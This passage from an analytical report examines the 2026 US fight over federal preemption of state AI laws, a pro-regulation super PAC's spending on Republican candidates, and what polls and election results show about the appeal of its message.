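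Blackburn released a 291-page draft in March 2026. The official summary from her office, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, no longer lists the preemption of state frontier laws. The draft keeps the testing programme and, like Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, would make taking part a condition of release. It would also let people harmed by AI sue developers. Latham & Watkins found that some parts of the draft have their own preemption rules, but that the section on children's safety would let states give minors greater protection. State frontier laws would probably survive under this version, unless a court found that they conflicted with the federal programme.

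Public First Action's Tennessee advertisement supported the act in February, when there was no draft, only an outline that would have overridden the state frontier laws. This support fits the group's condition for accepting preemption, because mandatory federal testing goes further than California's law, which relies mostly on what companies publish and report. It also shows that the network will accept preemption in practice and is not simply defending states' rights.

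Carson praised the draft in April as "a rulebook that puts people first" in a statement printed in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. Carson is also president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and he made the statement in that role, not for Public First Action.

Other conservatives disagreed about the bill. *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the bill's main provisions would do lasting damage to American technological leadership. One of its objections was that the bill would deny AI companies a "fair use" defence when they train models on copyrighted works. *Four Cheers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from the Institute for Family Studies, defended the bill as a way to stop technology companies from harming children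 and censoring speech.

Two days after the draft, the White House published its own framework, which called for Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and to rely on existing agencies and industry standards at the federal level. States could still enforce general laws, including those protecting children, and decide where companies may build data centres. The administration wanted Congress to pass a law by the end of 2026, according to Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). A law based on this framework would be hard to reconcile with Public First Action's condition, because it would remove state rules for developers and add few federal ones.

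### When are federal safeguards strong enough?

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill much closer to the network's dividing line. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them.

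Unlike the moratorium, the draft contained substantial federal rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed outside auditors to check their compliance twice a year, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Violations could cost them up to $1 million a day. The draft would also give legal protection to employees who reported problems. Trahan's office said that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

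ARI's Carson called preemption a "generational mistake". He objected that the draft would turn the existing floor on state rules into a federal ceiling, preventing states from responding to new dangers. ARI had already bought advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. In Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026), law professor Zephyr Teachout called the draft "an incredibly broad preemption regime".

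Carson's reaction is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the condition, because the draft's outside audits went beyond the disclosure rules in California's law and arguably would have made federal safeguards on frontier safety stronger. His objection makes more sense if "comprehensive" also means protecting children, making developers liable for harm, and letting states act on problems that Congress has not foreseen. Blackburn's bill did more on child protection and liability, and her March draft left more room for the states. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, offered a clearer rule: a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

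Anthropic, which funds Public First Action, wrote in July that transparency alone was no longer enough and that governments should eventually be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Public First Action has not publicly made that power a condition for preemption.

### The child safety bargain

In return for Congress blocking state AI laws, the White House was meanwhile offering to accept the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification, and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people from unauthorised digital copies of their voice or likeness. Free speech groups objected, according to Stan (2026) in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*.

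The offer included the children's law that Blackburn had demanded a year earlier, when she abandoned her compromise with Cruz. That might be enough for Republicans who care mainly about children. But none of the three measures would require anyone to test whether frontier models can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and states could lose their own laws on such risks. The bargain therefore meets one part of the network's agenda but undermines another, and the network's published condition does not specify which should take priority.

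### Preemption in December 2026

Congress had passed none of these plans by early December, a few weeks before the White House's deadline. *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. Transformer reported in December that the three main proposals to regulate frontier models would all leave stronger state laws in force. One of them, a revised bill from Trahan, no longer sets binding federal safety standards.

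State laws therefore remained enforceable unless a court blocked them. On 2 December, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* on a debate between Fiefia, EPIC's Alan Butler and Matt Schruers, who represented the technology industry. Smith (2026) writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that the midterms will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. Republicans elected with the PAC's help may then have to decide whether a federal law is strong enough to justify overriding their own states' laws.

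## How the PAC appeals to Republican voters, and what polls and elections show

Defending Our Values PAC argues that conservatives should lead in shaping AI policy, ahead of Silicon Valley executives, according to a Fox News story that News Radio KOTA reprinted in July 2026. The PAC's unnamed source in that story also cited protecting children and competing with China. Stewart had made a similar appeal a few days earlier on behalf of Public First Action. He said in a statement to Axios that AI executives had "spent millions telling Washington that any guardrail is an attack on innovation" and that "Republicans know better".

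### The populist case

Other conservatives were already making this case. Senator Hawley was betting that children's safety, fear of job losses and rising costs could turn his party against Big Tech, according to Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy* (2026). Amy Kremer, an early Tea Party leader who now works for a separate group called Humans First, wrote more angrily in The Washington Times (2026) that the billionaires who had "censored conservatives for years" now wanted to speak for Trump's MAGA movement. She said people at a conservative conference in Dallas told her they were worried about data centres, electricity prices and jobs. The PAC's message is narrower than hers because it takes no side on data centres.

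China is the hardest issue for the PAC's message, because opponents of regulation usually say that rules would help China win. Kremer replied that the people who say this also want to sell China the chips it needs. That exposes an inconsistency in some opponents' position, but rules could still hurt American developers.

Dorsey (2025), in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that safeguards help America win by making people willing to use AI. China's government can order people to use it, Dorsey wrote, but Americans will do so only if they trust it. Dorsey cited figures showing that 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, think AI products do more good than harm. The argument is stronger for the spread of AI through the economy than for the race to build the most capable models, which depends more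 on chips, energy and researchers than on public trust.

### What the advertisements talk about

The PAC's advertising doesn't always carry this message. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, an article for the investigative outlet Bellingcat. One example, a Defending Our Values advertisement for Carlos De La Cruz, a Republican running for the House in Texas, did not mention AI. Neither did an advertisement from the network's Democratic arm for Colin Allred, also in Texas. Koltai found that the network's super PACs, like those of Leading the Future, ran advertisements that seemed to support or criticise Trump depending on the audience.

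The Texas Tribune (2026) noticed the same pattern in the spring and linked it to polls showing that most voters were sceptical of AI. That explains why Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, would avoid the subject, but not why a group that wants stricter rules would, since scepticism should help it. The PAC's strategists probably thought Republican primary voters in San Antonio cared more about other issues. One advertisement cannot establish that for the whole campaign, but it suggests that the PAC saw AI as a reason to support a candidate, though not always as an issue that would win the candidate votes.

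Public First Action's own advertisements were much more direct, praising politicians for their positions on AI, whereas the De La Cruz advertisement was meant to win an election. The nonprofit's February advertisement for Senator Blackburn supported two bills by name. In July it began spending more than $7 million on advertisements presenting Senators Hawley, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, and Representative Byron Donalds, as conservatives who back AI regulation. Leading the Future had also funded a PAC supporting Donalds (WYSU, 2026). Public First Action planned more advertisements for a dozen Republicans who had supported tighter control of semiconductors, and for members who had kept preemption out of the defence bill.

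Blackburn used the theme when she ran for governor of Tennessee. Her campaign's *Marsha Blackburn Releases Latest TV Ad in Race for Tennessee Governor* (2026) describes an August advertisement in which the narrator credits her with taking on Big Tech "to protect our kids online". That line follows one about defeating a state income tax, and the case for her begins and ends with Trump's praise. Her campaign evidently thought the message was useful to a Republican, though as a supporting point.

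### The $15 million project

The PAC was already spending on candidates five months before it backed Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, whom Fox News wrongly described in July as its first investments. It was advertising for Senator Ricketts in February, according to Axios, and it spent almost $480,000 on De La Cruz before the Texas primary in March. Later in the same story, Fox called the two men the first beneficiaries of a new $15 million effort, which may be what its source meant.

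Fox also credited that $15 million effort to the PAC. Axios and the Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* credited it to Public First Action. The PAC's finances support their version, since it had raised little more than half that sum by the end of September. Fox's source may have counted the PAC's races as part of the nonprofit's wider campaign.

### Where the PAC spent its money

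The table uses Transformer's figures up to 1 December 2026. A dash means unconfirmed.

| Candidate | Race | PAC spending | Record or position on AI | Primary | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlos De La Cruz | House, Texas 35th | $1.49 million for | Wants stronger chip export controls and better security at AI labs | Won in runoff | Lost |
| Celeste Maloy | House, Utah 3rd | $998,739 for | Go-between for Utah lawmakers and the White House | Won | — |
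| Rhett Marques | House, Alabama 2nd | $959,908 for | — | Won | Lost |
| Alexandra Mealer | House, Texas 9th | $904,612 for | Wants uniform national rules and supports Trump's framework | Won | — |
| Scott Singer | House, Florida 25th | $857,426 for | — | — | — |
| Kevin Hern | Senate, Oklahoma | $808,341 for | — | — | — |
| John Cowan | — | $758,576 for | — | — | — |
| Daniel Franzese | House, Florida 25th | $740,265 against | — | — | — |
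| Pete Ricketts | Senate, Nebraska | $262,625 for | Introduced the SAFE Chips Act | Won | — |
| Briscoe Cain | — | $98,042 against | — | — | — |

By CNBC's count on 9 July, every candidate the PAC's network supported had won, except the New York Democrat Alex Bores. This implies that Maloy, Mealer and Ricketts won their primaries.

The PAC spent more on De La Cruz than on any other candidate, but the race it spent the most on was Florida's 25th District, where it put about $1.6 million into supporting Singer and attacking Franzese, another Republican. About 11% of the PAC's spending went to attacks, all against Republicans, so it was mainly choosing between candidates from the same party.

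The candidates' positions on AI vary widely. Ricketts has his own bill. Fox's source described only what the PAC hoped Marques and Singer would do in Congress. Mealer is the most surprising choice because she told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and looked forward to helping turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework is hard to reconcile with Public First Action's condition for accepting preemption. The PAC had spent about $234,000 on Mealer by the time of that April report and later spent about $670,000 more.

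### The Utah race

The clearest public dispute over who was paying for the PAC's advertisements came in Utah. Representative Maloy, Stewart's former legal counsel, had run for his seat when he left Congress. In June 2026 she faced Phil Lyman, a former state lawmaker, in the Republican primary for the 3rd District. The PAC did most of its spending for her in a single week, according to Deseret News, which ranked the support for her eighth in the country among AI-related election spending.

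Lyman cited the PAC's spending on Maloy's behalf as proof that she was complicit in Anthropic's effort to influence the rules for its own industry. "You don't need to coordinate with someone to know they're buying your steak dinner," he said. Maloy answered that her campaign could not coordinate with outside groups and was talking to voters about her "conservative record".

Anthropic's restriction on its gifts made Lyman's charge partly unfair, but that was hard to explain in a primary campaign, and Maloy could not name the PAC's real donors. Deseret News reported that founders of the biggest AI companies funded the super PACs on both sides. A group that tells conservatives to distrust Silicon Valley will be open to this attack as long as its best-known backer is an AI company.

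Maloy won anyway, but she was a sitting member of Congress with nearly $1 million of outside help, and nobody knows how many votes she lost because of the attack. Nate Blouin, a Democrat in the neighbouring 1st District, was making a similar argument at the same time. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $450,000 on television advertising for his opponent, Ben McAdams, and Blouin said billionaires were trying to buy the seat.

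### Is AI regulation an "80/20 issue"?

Stewart told Deseret News that regulating AI was "an 80/20 issue" and "not particularly partisan". The newspaper traced the claim to surveys in which 80% of voters wanted government guardrails on AI even if they slowed development.

That description closely matches a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults from April and May 2025. Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Overall, 80% chose the rules, 9% chose speed, and the rest were unsure. Among Republicans, 79% chose the rules, compared with 88% of Democrats. On this wording, Stewart is right, and "80/20" understates his side's lead.

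The wording is very general, though, and many people who want to "maintain rules" for safety and data security might oppose a particular testing law or a new federal regulator. The survey also predates the PAC. Since then, President Trump has called concerns about AI a "HOAX", and Republican voters sometimes change their minds when he takes a side.

Preemption is a more specific test. Dorsey cited a late 2025 poll in which 57% of Americans opposed adding preemption to the defence bill and 19% supported it. Dorsey did not give the sample, the exact question or the Republican figure, but the totals set an upper limit on Republican support. If Republicans made up 45% of the sample, at most about 42% of them supported preemption, and that would require every supporter to be a Republican. Most of the other Republicans may have had no opinion, since about a quarter of the whole sample took neither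 side. That is not surprising for a question about attaching a legal doctrine to a military bill.

In the same poll, 90% would put protecting children from chatbots ahead of "advancing and subsidizing the AI industry". Few people would choose a subsidy for technology companies over children's safety, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would judge an actual bill with drawbacks. Kremer also cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 80% of Americans were concerned about AI and 74% thought the government was doing too little to regulate it, but she gave no figures for Republicans.

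None of these questions measures how much people care about AI rules. A Republican can want them and still vote on immigration, prices or loyalty to Trump, so a candidate who ignores AI may lose no votes. Stewart's figure supports the claim that Republican politicians can favour AI rules without offending their voters, but it is much weaker evidence that doing so will win them elections.

### Democratic attacks over the moratorium

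Some Democrats also saw AI as an issue that could win votes. In September 2026 Rob Flaherty, who had run digital strategy for President Biden, and Karthik Ganapathy, a former aide to Senator Bernie Sanders, started a super PAC called Tomorrow Together. It spent $4 million on advertisements against four House Republicans in close races, according to Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026), which summarised a Politico report. Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania, Juan Ciscomani of Arizona, Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin and Tom Barrett of Michigan had all backed the failed moratorium on state AI laws.

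Some of the advertisements warned that chatbots could "groom" children and blamed the Republicans for trying to block state safety laws. Others linked the vote to data centres, job losses and "the end of the world". Tomorrow Together's own polling found that bans on state AI rules were even less popular than building data centres. Ganapathy said Republicans were "on the wrong side of an 80-20 issue", almost the same figure Stewart used. A group's private polling is weak evidence, especially when the group is using the results to raise money. Flaherty himself called the campaign "as much an experiment as it is an ad buy".

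The attack also simplified the record. The moratorium was one provision in a huge tax and spending bill, so a vote for the bill was not a vote on AI alone. In July, Barrett had joined two Democrats to introduce a bill requiring human control over the military's use of lethal AI weapons. Gold (2026) reported in *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* that the group later spent another $2.5 million against Senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas. Both men had voted with the 99 to 1 majority to remove the moratorium from the bill.

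These attacks help Stewart by giving Republicans a practical reason to oppose preemption, since a member who had opposed it would be harder to attack. But if Democrats keep attacking Republicans over AI, voters may come to see regulation as a Democratic cause, and the issue would no longer be "not particularly partisan".

### What the election results can show

The PAC's candidates did well in primaries, but so did those backed by the opposing network, Leading the Future. By CNBC's count in early July, Public First Action's network had backed candidates in 11 races and lost one. Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters. Because the two networks had opposing messages, voters' agreement with them about AI cannot explain both records. It is much more likely that both chose candidates who were already strong. Brian Roberts,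 a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups' strategy was "to elect kindred spirits".

Trump endorsed Marques, who won a crowded August primary, according to CBS News' *Trump-backed candidate wins crowded GOP primary in Alabama's newly drawn 2nd District* (2026). His endorsement is another possible explanation for the win. In a Republican primary, it can matter far more than a super PAC's advertisements, and the result alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

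De La Cruz's race is the best evidence that the PAC made a difference. He came second in the March primary with 27.1% of the vote, behind state representative John Lujan's 32.5%, and then beat Lujan in the May runoff, according to Ballotpedia's *Carlos De La Cruz (R) defeated John Lujan (R)* (2026). Between the two votes, the PAC spent about another $1 million supporting him. But he also had Trump's endorsement, and the Bellingcat example shows that at least some of the PAC's ads for him didn't mention AI. Even if the money won him the nomination, that would show that the advertising worked, not that the AI message appealed to voters.

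In November, De La Cruz lost to the Democrat Johnny Garcia, although Republicans had redrawn the district to help themselves (Associated Press, 2026). Trump would have carried the new district by 10 points, and in May The Texas Tribune (2026) had described De La Cruz as the favourite to win. Marques also lost, to Shomari Figures, by 46.2% to 53.8% (Knowles, 2026).

These defeats are equally weak evidence against the message. No Republican running statewide carried Marques's district (Everett, 2026, *Not a single statewide Republican won in Alabama's 2nd Congressional District*), so almost any Republican would probably have lost there. In Texas, De La Cruz's sister Monica lost her House seat on the same night (CBS News, 2026, *Democrat Bobby Pulido flips crucial South Texas district*). It was a bad election for Republicans, regardless of their views on AI. The PAC had also finished nearly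 all its spending on De La Cruz by June, so its advertisements were months old when most people voted.

General elections could have tested the message better, but the AI groups mostly stayed out of close ones. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million for and against Bores in New York. That race was the most direct fight between them, and the pro-regulation side's candidate lost. However, a Democratic primary in Manhattan is weak evidence of how Republicans in Alabama would respond to the message.

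To find out whether the AI message changes how Republicans vote, someone would have to randomly assign Republicans to see either an advertisement about AI or a different one, then compare how the two groups intended to vote. Public First Action's $15 million project included money for polling conservatives, which could have paid for such an experiment.
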